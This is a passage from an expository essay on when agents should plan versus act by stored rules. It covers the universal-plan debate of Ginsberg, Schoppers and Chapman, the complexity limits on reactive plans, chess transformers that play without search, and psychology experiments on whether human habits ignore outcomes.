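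The decision depends on how much an agent can expect to gain from thinking and how long the thinking takes. Suppose the parcel robot needs 2 seconds to check for a better route, and a better route would save 30 seconds. If there is a 5% chance of finding one, checking saves 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 seconds on average, which is less than the 2 seconds it takes. If people start moving the furniture more often and the chance rises to 10%, checking saves 3 seconds on average and is worthwhile. The robot can't know whether a particular check will find a better route without doing it, but it or its designer can estimate the chance from experience.

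*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing policies of this kind. An agent moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Pollack and Ringuette used it to evaluate a version of the strategy that Pollack had proposed with Bratman and Israel. They considered it an open question whether the alternative, compiling every decision in advance, would be feasible in complex domains.

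*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which complete their current plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Each agent's score was measured as a proportion of the points it could have earned. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that rarely needed to change. When the world changed quickly, the bold agents kept heading for holes that no longer existed, and the cautious ones did better.

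No single frequency of planning is best in every environment. An agent can also reconsider its plan only after certain events. Kinny and Georgeff tested agents that reconsidered when the hole they were heading for disappeared. This is in effect a reactive rule about when to plan, and applying it takes very little computation.

The same question arises for agents that use large language models and write their plans as text. ReAct, a common method, prompts the model to reason in writing before every action. Davide Paglieri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found that planning before every action used a lot of computation and worsened performance on long tasks, but never planning also limited performance. Frequent planning may hurt performance because each new plan gives the agent another chance to abandon a good one.

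Paglieri and colleagues then trained models to choose when to plan, first with artificial examples of this behaviour and then with reinforcement learning in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The resulting agents learned from less experience and achieved more complex objectives than the comparison agents.

These results answer the part of the objection about an endless regress. An agent can use a fixed or learned rule to decide when to plan, and that rule doesn't have to be perfect, since unnecessary planning often wastes only a little time. Failing to plan can do much more harm, and it is most likely when an unfamiliar situation looks like a familiar one. Theo-Agent plans only when none of its rules applies, so it doesn't plan when a rule applies but gives the wrong action. Kowalski's crow loses its cheese in the same way, because it already has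 a response to praise.

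## Can a set of rules cover every situation?

An agent that plans only when none of its rules applies would never need to plan if it had a good rule for every situation. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) describes a planner that writes such rules automatically. Schoppers noted that people had previously programmed reactive robots by hand.

A conventional planner takes a starting state and a goal and returns one course of action. Schoppers's planner takes only the goal and a description of the available actions. The starting state and later events are unknown, so the planner has to work out a reaction for each class of situations that might arise. Schoppers called the result a *universal plan*. The agent finds its current situation in the plan, takes the action given there, and repeats the process. If someone sabotages its work, the next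 lookup gives it an action suited to the new situation.

A universal plan is useful only if its actions lead to the goal whenever the agent can still reach it. Assigning some action to every situation is easy but doesn't guarantee this. The five rules for the parcel errand cover every situation, yet they can leave the robot reaching for an empty hook.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

Matthew Ginsberg, an AI researcher at Stanford, attacked the idea in AI Magazine two years later. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), set aside the time needed to work out a universal plan and argued that even storing one would usually be impractical. His argument runs as follows:

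1. A universal plan assigns to every situation something the agent can do immediately. "Stop and make a plan" doesn't count.
2. The agent has n yes-or-no sensors. Every combination of readings can occur, and the readings contain all the information it needs to choose an action. It therefore faces 2ⁿ situations.
3. If there are a actions, each of which the agent can perform or not, it has 2ᵃ possible responses to each situation. The number of universal plans is 2ᵃ multiplied by itself 2ⁿ times.
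4. The agent stores its plan as a circuit of g gates, each with two inputs and one output. There are 16 types of gate, and each gate input and each action can be wired to any gate or sensor, so there are at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits.
5. Each circuit expresses only one plan, so there must be at least as many circuits as plans if every plan is to have one.

Ginsberg concludes that a typical universal plan needs a number of gates on the order of 2ⁿ.

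Each extra sensor doubles the number of situations and squares the number of plans. With two sensors and one action, there are 4 situations and 16 plans. With five sensors, there are 32 situations and more than 4 billion plans. With 30, there are over a billion situations, and the number of plans has more than 300 million digits. Ginsberg's formula then requires about 20 million gates, which would fit on a modern chip. But for 100 sensors, equivalent to a camera with 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, it requires more than 10²⁷ gates.

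Settling for roughly the right action doesn't help. A typical circuit is still exponentially large even if it only has to decide whether to act at all.

Almost all mappings from situations to actions have no compact description, but the mappings an agent would want may still have one. For example, the rule "sound the alarm if any of the 30 sensors is on" covers about a billion situations with 29 two-input gates. In a typical mapping, by contrast, knowing the right action for some situations doesn't help you predict the rest. Still, a mapping can be useful without being compact, so counting mappings alone can't settle whether universal plans are practical.

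Ginsberg saw this gap and thought Schoppers had to fill it by showing that real tasks have compact plans. He was pessimistic because of cases like one of Schoppers's own, in which a baby wanders among the blocks an agent is trying to stack. If the baby keeps moving the first block while the agent fetches the second, a person in the agent's place might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. The choice can depend on whose baby it is, since people can discipline their own more effectively.

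Ginsberg's other example was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Nilsson had written a universal plan for this task, but it relied on special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to clear another. Ginsberg thought it unsurprising that a plan could be small if the sensors did most of the computation.

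The counting argument is also a problem for planners, because a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. Ginsberg replied that people solve problems by figuring out what to do, so a machine should be able to do it too, at least in a predictable world. But that predictability could also make the rules compact.

### Chapman's answer

Chapman (1989) began his reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, which the magazine printed straight after Ginsberg's article, by pointing out that the counting argument applies to any computation. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because an arbitrary function of the pixels needs an exponentially large circuit. Vision is possible because images are not arbitrary: many combinations of pixels never occur, and a system can sort the others into categories with little computation. Chapman expected the same to be true of the relationship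 between perception and action.

Chapman also replied that an agent can keep some information about what it has been doing. A universal plan, as Ginsberg defined it, always gives the same action for the same sensor readings. Pengi can give different actions for the same readings because its visual markers stay where it last put them. Chapman cited John Tsotsos's result that a small amount of stored information can reduce the circuitry needed for vision from exponential to linear in the number of pixels.

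He then wrote a program, Blockhead, to solve a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies the rightmost tower of lettered blocks. It has no list of where the blocks are. Its visual system, which is similar to Pengi's, puts a handful of markers on the scene and reports whether each is over a block, the table or empty space, and the letter on any block. A circuit of 152 gates directs the markers and the hand.

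Blockhead starts by putting a marker on any block. It moves the marker down until it hits the table, moves it back up one block, and jumps it to the right until there is nothing further to the right. The marker is now at the bottom of the tower to copy. Blockhead reads the letter there, finds another block with the same letter, and moves a marker up from that block to the top of whatever is piled on it. It moves the top block to the table and repeats this until the matching block is clear. Then it puts that block in place, moves its first marker up to the next letter in the model, and repeats the routine. When that marker reaches empty space, the copy is finished.

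Chapman showed Blockhead solving a problem with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. Blockhead can ignore most of the differences between arrangements. When it digs out a block, for example, it doesn't matter which blocks are on top, because they all go on the table. Blockhead can also see its progress in the half-built copy, which stays where it is, and needs only one marker to show where the next block goes.

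Blockhead's 152 gates do not include its visual system, which reads the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of from an image. Ginsberg could therefore have repeated his complaint about Nilsson's sensors, but it would have been weaker here because Blockhead's operations for moving markers are not specific to towers of blocks. Chapman says the exception is reading letters, and that colours, which human vision can handle directly, could be used instead.

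Blockhead shows that the number of situations is a poor measure of how many rules a task needs. It doesn't show that every task has such a convenient procedure, and Chapman, who wrote the program in a day, called both it and the problem trivial. He still thought many tasks needed plans, but he rejected the combined systems that other researchers were proposing. He thought planning took so much computation, and reactive systems looked ahead so little, that the two would be useless even together. Theo-Agent got faster by turning its own plans into rules, which suggests that his judgment was too harsh.

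### Rules as stored answers

Schoppers (1989) gave a different defence in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*. A cache stores answers so that a system doesn't have to work them out again. Schoppers argued that universal plans do this for classes of situations, using more memory to reduce the average time an agent needs to choose an action. He considered both extremes of this trade-off undesirable, but thought it worth using more memory than Ginsberg wanted.

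If the rules of Mitchell's rubbish-bin robot covered 95% of the situations it met, it would need about 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 34.3 = 1.9 seconds on average to choose an action. That would be much faster than planning every time, but the robot would still need about 34.3 seconds to choose an action in an emergency that its rules didn't cover.

*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) begins with a distinction that Ginsberg thought all three accepted. Pure reactive plans specify an action for every situation. Caching plans specify actions for only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. This distinction narrows the dispute considerably, because the counting argument concerns plans that cover every situation. Ginsberg's original article had already accepted preparing for all the reasonably likely situations, or even the vaguely likely ones. He thought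 the main difficulty was deciding what to do when no stored answer applied. Finding the right stored answer was a smaller problem, and Schoppers's decision trees had cut the time it took by only about 30%.

In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) rejected Ginsberg's assumption that every combination of sensor readings can occur. If block A is on block B, for example, B cannot also be on A. He estimated that a plan covering w possible states should have an average size of about w / log w. A world of N blocks has roughly Nᴺ states, but his actual universal plans grew only as N³. For nine blocks, Nᴺ is about 387 million and N³ is 729. He attributed the difference to variables, which let one rule apply to any block that fits its description. Blockhead's markers reduce the number of rules it needs in much the same way.

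### Small, fast and complete

These figures concern blocks, which might be an unusually easy case. Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), asked what universal plans can do for planning problems in general. They wanted a plan to be small and fast, meaning that the memory it needs and the time it takes to choose each action grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem description. They also required *acceptance-completeness*, which means that if the goal is reachable from the current state, an agent that follows the plan must get there in a finite number of steps, however indirect the route.

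They proved that universal plans cannot meet all these requirements for every planning problem unless something called the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of levels of difficulty. If a panel of switches is wired to a lamp, a first-level question is whether any setting of the switches lights the lamp. Finding such a setting might take a long time, but anyone can check one quickly by trying it. In a second-level question, two people each control half the switches, and we ask whether the first can choose a setting that lights the lamp whatever the second does. Checking a proposed setting now involves every possible response to it. Each further level adds another turn. The hierarchy collapses if every question above some level can be rewritten as one at that level. Most complexity theorists believe it doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved this.

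The proof turns a universal plan into a method for solving a famous puzzle. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Solving it means deciding whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. In Jonsson and Bäckström's version, an agent sets the variables one by one, can never change a value, and marks each condition as it satisfies it. The actions and the goal depend only on n, and the starting state specifies which conditions are in the puzzle, so one universal plan would have to handle every puzzle with n variables.

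An agent following this plan would finish or give up within 8n³ + 2n actions. If the plan were small and each choice fast, the agent would solve every such puzzle quickly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. The solutions here are fairly short, unlike the billion-step plan for the binary counter. The problem is hard because the agent can't take back a bad early choice.

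A plan can cover every situation if it is allowed to be large. The designer can store the best action for every state in a decision tree that tests one fact at a time. With 30 facts, the agent finds its action after 30 tests, though the tree may have over a billion endpoints.

If slow responses are acceptable, the agent can run a planner before every action and carry out only the first step of the result. This counts as a universal plan because it gives an action for every state. The planner has to find the *shortest* plan each time. Otherwise, if the lamp in the corridor is off, it might produce the plan "switch on the lamp, then pick up the parcel". Once the lamp is on, it might produce "switch off the lamp, then pick up the parcel". Either plan would work if carried out in full, but the agent would take only the first step of each and switch the lamp on and off forever.

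So the theorem gives planners no advantage over rules when both must be small and fast, because a planner that always answered quickly would itself be one of the universal plans that Jonsson and Bäckström ruled out. A planner's advantage is that it can spend longer on a difficult case.

Blockhead doesn't conflict with these results because it never looks for the shortest solution. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* shows that finding a plan for rearranging blocks is NP-hard only if the plan has to be the shortest. Bart Selman proved in 1994 that, under a standard assumption, small and fast universal plans cannot always produce the shortest solution in the blocks world.

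Jonsson and Bäckström warned against reading their theorem too negatively, because they thought universal plans could still have great advantages in rapidly changing environments. They wanted to know which kinds of problem have universal plans that are small and choose actions quickly. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström later found such a class by letting the plan make random choices and weakening the completeness requirement to match. Planning in this class is as hard as planning in general, so a plan that chooses actions quickly probably takes an extremely long route to the goal in the worst case. In their experiments, neither their randomized planner nor GRAPHPLAN was consistently faster.

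### Chess without search

Ginsberg had also used chess as an example. A player can work out how to win the opponent's queen and leave the rest for later, but a universal plan needs a response to every possible reply. Moving one piece by a single square can also completely change the best move. He therefore saw no reason to think that a reasonable number of gates could hold a universal plan for winning.

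Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested something close to this 35 years later in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and would have taken about 8,864 days if the searches had run one at a time. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict these estimates from the position and the move. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It plays by scoring each legal move and picking the best, without simulating what happens next.

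| Player | Searches during play | Rating in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

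The transformer could not have done this by memorising positions, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data and almost every new game soon reaches positions nobody has played before. In Schoppers's terms, it is a compressed cache of Stockfish's searches, and it also supplies answers for positions Stockfish never examined.

This counts against Ginsberg's view that approximate universal plans suit only activities such as locomotion and video games. But the approximation had clear limits in 2024. The transformer failed 4.6% of the puzzles, and it was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had trained it, so Stockfish would be expected to take about 91% of the points between them. The transformer was also given only the current position, so it needed a workaround for the rule that a game is drawn if a position occurs three times. This is a small example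 of Chapman's point about stored information.

Ginsberg also objected that an agent can't easily improve an approximate plan by thinking for longer. He suggested that cognitive tasks differ from others because thinking for longer can improve performance on them. The results for Leela support him, since 400 simulations raised its rating by 566 points over its move-choosing network alone.

Ruoss and colleagues called their transformer's level "grandmaster" because it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against bots there, it reached only 2299. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word because nobody has tested such networks in slow games, where players have hours to think. The newer Leela network BT4 has a similar reputation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, without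 searching, won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

Chess engines that search remain very strong. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, though these are on a different scale from the Lichess ratings.

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) tried to improve on simply imitating the choices of a chess engine that searches ahead. It trained a network to predict future moves as well as the next one. This network was rated 653 points higher than one that predicted only the next move, and 542 points higher than one that ran 100 search simulations. These were weak players trained on only 10,000 games, so the result doesn't show that such a network could beat a strong engine. The network is also a doubtful example of acting by rules alone, because it uses predictions about the future to choose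 a move. Even ordinary chess networks may look ahead internally, although *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) finds that their learned preferences can override this lookahead.

Researchers can also test coverage with positions unlike those in training. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) does this with a transformer that can propose a move for any arrangement of the board, and presents the results as evidence that the model combines what it has learned in new ways.

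Miłosz and colleagues started from BT4, a chess network that had learned to imitate the choices of a search. They argue that this is poor preparation for playing without search, because a player that can't search makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. They had the network play against itself without search and learn from the results. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles, and from 77% to 81% on positions with a forced checkmate in four moves. Its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly.

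A copy trained on puzzles alone made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in play. The 95.4% in the table is therefore a poor guide to how well a network handles the positions that come up in a whole game.

The self-play training mostly corrected near misses. The original network had ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. The training recovered no solutions where the network had given the right move a probability below about 5%.

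## Does human routine ignore outcomes?

The largest chess transformer picks its moves without searching, but it learned from an engine that had checked where each move would lead. Human routines may have a similar history. Someone may have chosen their route to work because it was the quickest and now follow it without thinking about speed.

Psychologists have tried to find out whether people in the middle of a routine still consider outcomes, a question Agre's case against plans left open. They call an action *goal-directed* if it depends on what the person expects it to produce and how much they want that result. A *habit*, in the strict sense, is a learned link by which a cue triggers a response without the person considering the outcome.

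### How often people act out of habit

For *How habitual is everyday life* (2025), Rebar, Vincent and colleagues asked 105 adults in the UK and Australia what they were doing at six points each day for a week. They distinguished starting an action from carrying it out, since a person might deliberately decide to drive to the shops and then change gear out of habit. By the participants' own ratings, habit started 65% of actions and helped carry out 88%, and 76% matched the person's intentions.

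The University of Surrey's press release *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) adds that 46% of actions were both triggered by habit and intended. If all these percentages describe the same set of actions, subtraction gives the remaining percentages.

| | Intended | Not intended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started by habit | 46% | 19% | 65% |
| Not started by habit | 30% | 5% | 35% |
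| Total | 76% | 24% | 100% |

The table gives little support for the press release's claim that the 46% overlap is a sign that people form habits that support their goals. People intended 71% of the actions that habit started, but 86% of the others. If habit and intention were unrelated, the overlap would be 0.65 × 0.76 = 49%, slightly more than the actual figure. Still, people intended most of their habitual actions, so "started by habit" doesn't mean "done regardless of what the person wants".

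Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, had found lower figures in two diary studies of American students. A watch chimed every hour, and the students wrote down what they were doing and thinking. An action counted as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of actions in the first study, in which 70 students recorded one action an hour for a day, and 43% in the second, in which 209 students recorded everything they were doing at each chime over two days. Wood and colleagues had expected the second figure to be higher, because people who can list only one action tend to pick the one that needs their attention.

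These figures measure repetition, so they are closer to a count of routines in Agre's sense than of habits in the strict sense. Planners have such routines too.

In the first diary study, students were thinking about what they were doing during 40% of habits and 70% of other actions. In the second, the figures were 44% and 60%. Wood and colleagues counted generously, so a student who thought about getting back into shape while eating was counted as thinking about eating. Even by this standard, the students were thinking about something else during more than half of their habits.

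Someone whose mind wanders during an action may still be doing it for its outcome. People can report how often they do something, where they do it and whether they remember thinking about it, but they can't observe what caused it. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) seems to cover the same 105 adults. Participants rated how far they agreed that they had decided to do each action "automatically" and "without thinking". Someone who steps around a puddle would probably agree with both, even though they did it to keep their shoes dry. The average rating was 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, so any percentage of "habitual" actions also depends on which rating the researchers choose as the cutoff.

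Self-reports can also err in the other direction. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood (2022) tracked 112 students' coffee drinking. Habit predicted when the students drank coffee about as well as tiredness did, but the students attributed their drinking mostly to tiredness. People seem to prefer explanations based on their feelings or desires, so some who report a reason for a routine action may have made it up afterwards.

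### Changing the outcome

Experimenters can avoid relying on reports by using outcome devaluation, psychologists' version of the test by changed goals. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed it with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure.

A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then take it away from the lever and make the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. They then return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn by trial and error to press less because the result was now unpleasant, and even an agent with no idea of outcomes could learn that way. Without pellets, the rat can adjust only by combining its knowledge that the lever produces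 pellets with the fact that it no longer wants them.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a devalued food than for one they still want. After much longer training, they keep pressing for food they no longer want. Adams and Dickinson concluded that repetition had turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

As with the two parcel robots, nobody could have distinguished the rats with a habit from the others by watching them before the devaluation. A rat that has pressed a lever every day for a week has a routine, but whether it also has a habit depends on how long the training lasted.

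Rats in mazes may show the same change in their visible behavior. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, cite observations of rats that pause at a junction and turn their heads from one path to the other before choosing. The pauses become much rarer with practice, which suggests the rats have stopped comparing the options.

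A related test, *contingency degradation*, keeps the reward equally attractive but stops it from depending on the action. An animal that presses a lever because it expects food should stop when pressing no longer makes food more likely.

In both tests, if behaviour changes, the subject was almost certainly acting for the sake of the outcome. Unchanged behaviour is harder to interpret. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, lists several explanations besides habit: the experimenters may not have made the reward unpleasant enough, they may have tested too few subjects to detect a change, or the subject may have been pursuing another goal.

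### Trying to create habits in people

For years, only one experiment had found that longer training made people's actions less sensitive to outcomes. In that 2009 experiment, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two kinds of snack, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

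Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect and failed every time. In their first experiment, 74 students at Cambridge wore electrodes on both wrists. A white shape on the left of the screen meant the student would get a shock to the left wrist unless they pressed the left pedal within three quarters of a second. The right side worked the same way. One group practised each signal twice and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist, told the student so, and showed the signals again. A student with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist, but longer practice did not make this more common.

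Of the other four experiments, one replaced the shocks with a loud noise, one used a computer game in which some rewards lost their value, and two followed Tricomi's snack procedure. The pedal experiment may have been too short to build a habit, since 99 trials take only about a quarter of an hour and people build their everyday habits over months or years. This objection is weaker against the two snack experiments, because they copied the one procedure that had worked.

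Two other teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, later repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found that longer training made no difference. But most of their participants, whether trained for one day or three, kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten too much of. Both teams suggested that the task created habits so readily that one day of training was enough.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) thought it more likely that these people still wanted the food. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat what they earned. They might have been saving it for later, trying to do well in the experiment, or pressing keys out of boredom. Some might also have stopped eating before they were full.

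To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. After training, one of the two rewards turned into a loss, which left little reason to go on earning it. They analysed results from 107 students, 55 of whom trained for one day and 52 for three. Longer training again had no effect, but this time most participants in both groups adjusted their behaviour. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for those who didn't, and some of them had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found the same connection between weak devaluation and apparent habits when they reanalysed the two earlier teams' data.

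This undermines the idea that people form rigid habits in a day and raises doubts about other studies that have used satiation to identify habits in individuals. A drop in a snack's average rating doesn't show that every participant lost interest in it, so someone who keeps pressing for the snack may still like it.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that used the other test, with designs and predictions publicly registered in advance. Participants saw a shape and could press a key once a second. During training, pressing earned coins with probability 0.6 and waiting earned nothing. In the test, pressing still earned coins with probability 0.6, but waiting earned them with probability 0.9. Over a two-minute block, someone who pressed every second could expect 72 rewards, while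 someone who never pressed could expect 108.

Each participant trained with two shapes over three days, one of them four times as often as the other (24 blocks versus 6 in the first experiment). If repetition builds habits, people should have found it harder to stop pressing for the shape they had practised more. The table gives the average share of one-second periods in which they pressed.

| Experiment | Less practised shape: training → test | More practised shape: training → test |
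|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% → 36% | 90% → 38% |
| 2 | 88% → 63% | 92% → 62% |
| 3 | 91% → 38% | 91% → 40% |

Practice made almost no difference. In the first experiment, the data favoured "no effect" over the predicted effect by about seven to one. Individuals varied widely around these averages, though. Some participants pressed a lot during the test, and many were poor at judging whether pressing produced or prevented the coins. A person who hasn't noticed that the rule has changed will keep pressing for goal-directed reasons.

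Experiments have detected habits more successfully when they made it hard for people to think. In a 2019 study, Robert Hardwick and colleagues trained people extensively to press a particular key for each of several unfamiliar letters, then changed which keys were correct. People learned the new keys easily and used them when they had enough time, but when they had to respond very quickly, they often pressed the old key even though they knew it was wrong.

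David Luque and colleagues measured how much longer people took to respond when a reward had changed. The delay grew with longer training, larger rewards and more time pressure, as expected if people have to suppress a stronger habit. This is probably the best evidence for an effect of training in people, because the study varied the amount of practice directly. But most participants still chose the right action, so the habit appeared only as a delay.

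Other ways of limiting thought also seem to make people act more from habit. Van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, gave people something else to keep in mind. In a food-choice task, Katie Wood, Seabrooke and Mitchell (2023), in *Action slips in food choices*, found that a cue could make people respond in a way that didn't fit the food they were trying to get. McLaurin and colleagues' participants rated their actions as more habitual when they were sleepier than usual, although sleepiness explained only 2% of the variation.

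People do acquire responses that can start before they have considered their goals. In the laboratory, they mostly suppress these responses when they have a second or two to spare. If the same is true outside, many routine actions could begin as reactions and still be corrected, since few people make breakfast under the time pressure of Hardwick's experiment. But people at home are also more distracted than volunteers in a laboratory, and nobody has just told them that the rewards have changed.

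### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Computational neuroscientists have proposed an explanation of why an animal would have both habits and goal-directed actions. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested that the brain estimates the value of an action in two ways, from stored values (model-free) and from a world model (model-based), and relies more on whichever estimate is less uncertain. The animal adjusts a stored value after every reward:

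new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far each experience moves the stored value. (If the action leads to further choices, the animal also adds the value of the best one.)

If pellets become disgusting while the rat is away from the lever, the stored value of pressing stays high until the rat presses and gets a disgusting pellet. A model-based estimate of that value falls as soon as the rat learns that pellets are disgusting.

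Researchers often use a game called the *two-step task* to tell the two methods apart in people. In a simplified version, the player presses a left or a right button and ends up in a red or a blue room, which may contain a coin. The left button leads to the red room 70% of the time and the blue room 30% of the time, and the right button reverses these percentages. The chance of a coin in each room changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

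Suppose everything starts with a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. The player presses left, happens to arrive in the blue room, and finds a coin worth 1. A model-free player raises the value of the left button to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The right button stays at 0.5, so this player is more likely to press left again.

A model-based player raises the value of the *blue room* to 0.6 and recalculates both buttons:

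- left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

This player now favours the right button, which got no reward but usually leads to the blue room. If the coin had been in the red room, both players would have favoured the left button, so only rounds with an unlikely transition distinguish the two.

People's choices in the two-step task usually show a mixture of the two patterns. This suggests that they use outcomes in both ways, even in a game too short to become routine. The mixture is weaker evidence for habits, because a player who has misunderstood which button leads where can look model-free while trying to plan.

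Keramati and colleagues asked when it is worth taking the time to make a prediction. They assume that stored values are available at once but may be wrong, and that the goal-directed system is slow but accurate. In their model, the animal also keeps track of how uncertain each stored value is. It deliberates about an action if the expected benefit of knowing its true value is greater than the cost of the time:

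benefit of knowing > average reward per second × seconds of thought

Learning an action's true value helps only if it would change the choice. If action A is worth 10 points and action B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12 (8 on average), the animal would choose A based on the averages. If it could find out what B was worth, it would switch half the time and gain 2 points each time it did, so the information is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. If thinking takes 2 seconds and the animal normally gains 0.3 points a second, it forgoes 0.6 points by thinking, so it should think. At 0.8 points a second it would forgo 1.6 points, so it should act on its stored values instead.

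With experience, the animal becomes more certain. Once it knows that B is worth between 7 and 9, no value in that range would make it give up A, so thinking about B has no benefit. The model thus reproduces the rats' shift from goal-directed action to habit. When two actions are about equally good, a small correction to either value could still change the choice, so the model also reproduces animals' continued sensitivity to outcomes in such cases, even after long training.

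The parcel robot made the same comparison of time and benefit when deciding whether to check for a better route. Both comparisons rely on an estimate that may be out of date. If the reward for A became worthless, the animal's stored values would not change until it tried A again, so it would keep judging that it had no need to deliberate. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a problem of this kind. When people are told that things have changed, their knowledge of outcomes improves at once, but the stored values that determine whether they deliberate do not. In experiments, people who are told about a change usually adapt quite well, so they must have some other way of noticing when to deliberate.

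On this account, habits change in response to outcomes a person has experienced, but not to news about them. Someone with a stored value for a café would still go there on the day they heard it had changed hands, but would go less often after several bad lunches. Other models leave outcomes out more completely. Kevin Miller and colleagues proposed one in which habits repeat whatever a person has often done in that situation, whether or not it was rewarded. In that model, bad lunches would weaken the habit only if they led the person to start eating somewhere else.

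### The dispute over what drives a habit

Wendy Wood, who led the diary studies, thinks habits belong to a separate system. In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (2021), she, Asaf Mazar and David Neal argue that people who repeat a rewarded action in a stable setting gradually associate the setting with the action. The setting then brings the action to mind directly, and they will usually do it unless they have the time and motivation to stop themselves. A habit can serve a goal without depending on it. Someone who fastens a seat belt out of habit is safer, but doesn't need to think of safety, even unconsciously, each time they get into a car.

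If the systems are separate, we should be able to disrupt one and leave the other intact. Wood cites a study of students who had moved to a new university. Those with strong exercise habits kept them up, whatever their intentions, if they could exercise in a similar place. If the place was different, only those with strong intentions continued. In another study, people tired themselves out by using their weaker hand for everyday tasks. On those days they did fewer of the things they only did occasionally, but kept up their habits, including the ones that worked against their goals. In studies of brain damage, Parkinson's disease can impair the gradual learning of habits and leave deliberate learning intact, while amnesia can do the reverse.

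Moors, Boddez and De Houwer, in *The power of goal-directed processes in the causation of emotional and other actions*, accept that both stimulus-driven and goal-directed processes cause actions, but reject the usual view that the stimulus-driven ones normally prevail. On that view, goal-directed processes are slow, so the stimulus-driven response comes first and the person can at best correct it. Moors and colleagues reply that a goal-directed process can be as simple as representing one action, one outcome, how likely the action is to produce that outcome, and how much the person wants it. This could happen quickly and without awareness. Since it would also give better results than a fixed response, they think the mind should use it by default.

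They think habits can control behavior mainly in two situations: when there is too little time or attention for even a simple goal-directed process to finish, and when a person's goal is too general to determine each step. For example, a driver may set out for work without thinking about which way to turn. Habit can then take the driver into the usual street even if roadworks have closed it, because the driver had no goal about that turn to compete with the habit.

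Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the same observations. In one of Wood's main examples, people who often ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale, although they said they disliked it, while people without the habit ate less of it. De Houwer suggests that for regular popcorn eaters, a film may feel incomplete without popcorn, so they put up with the taste for the sake of the experience.

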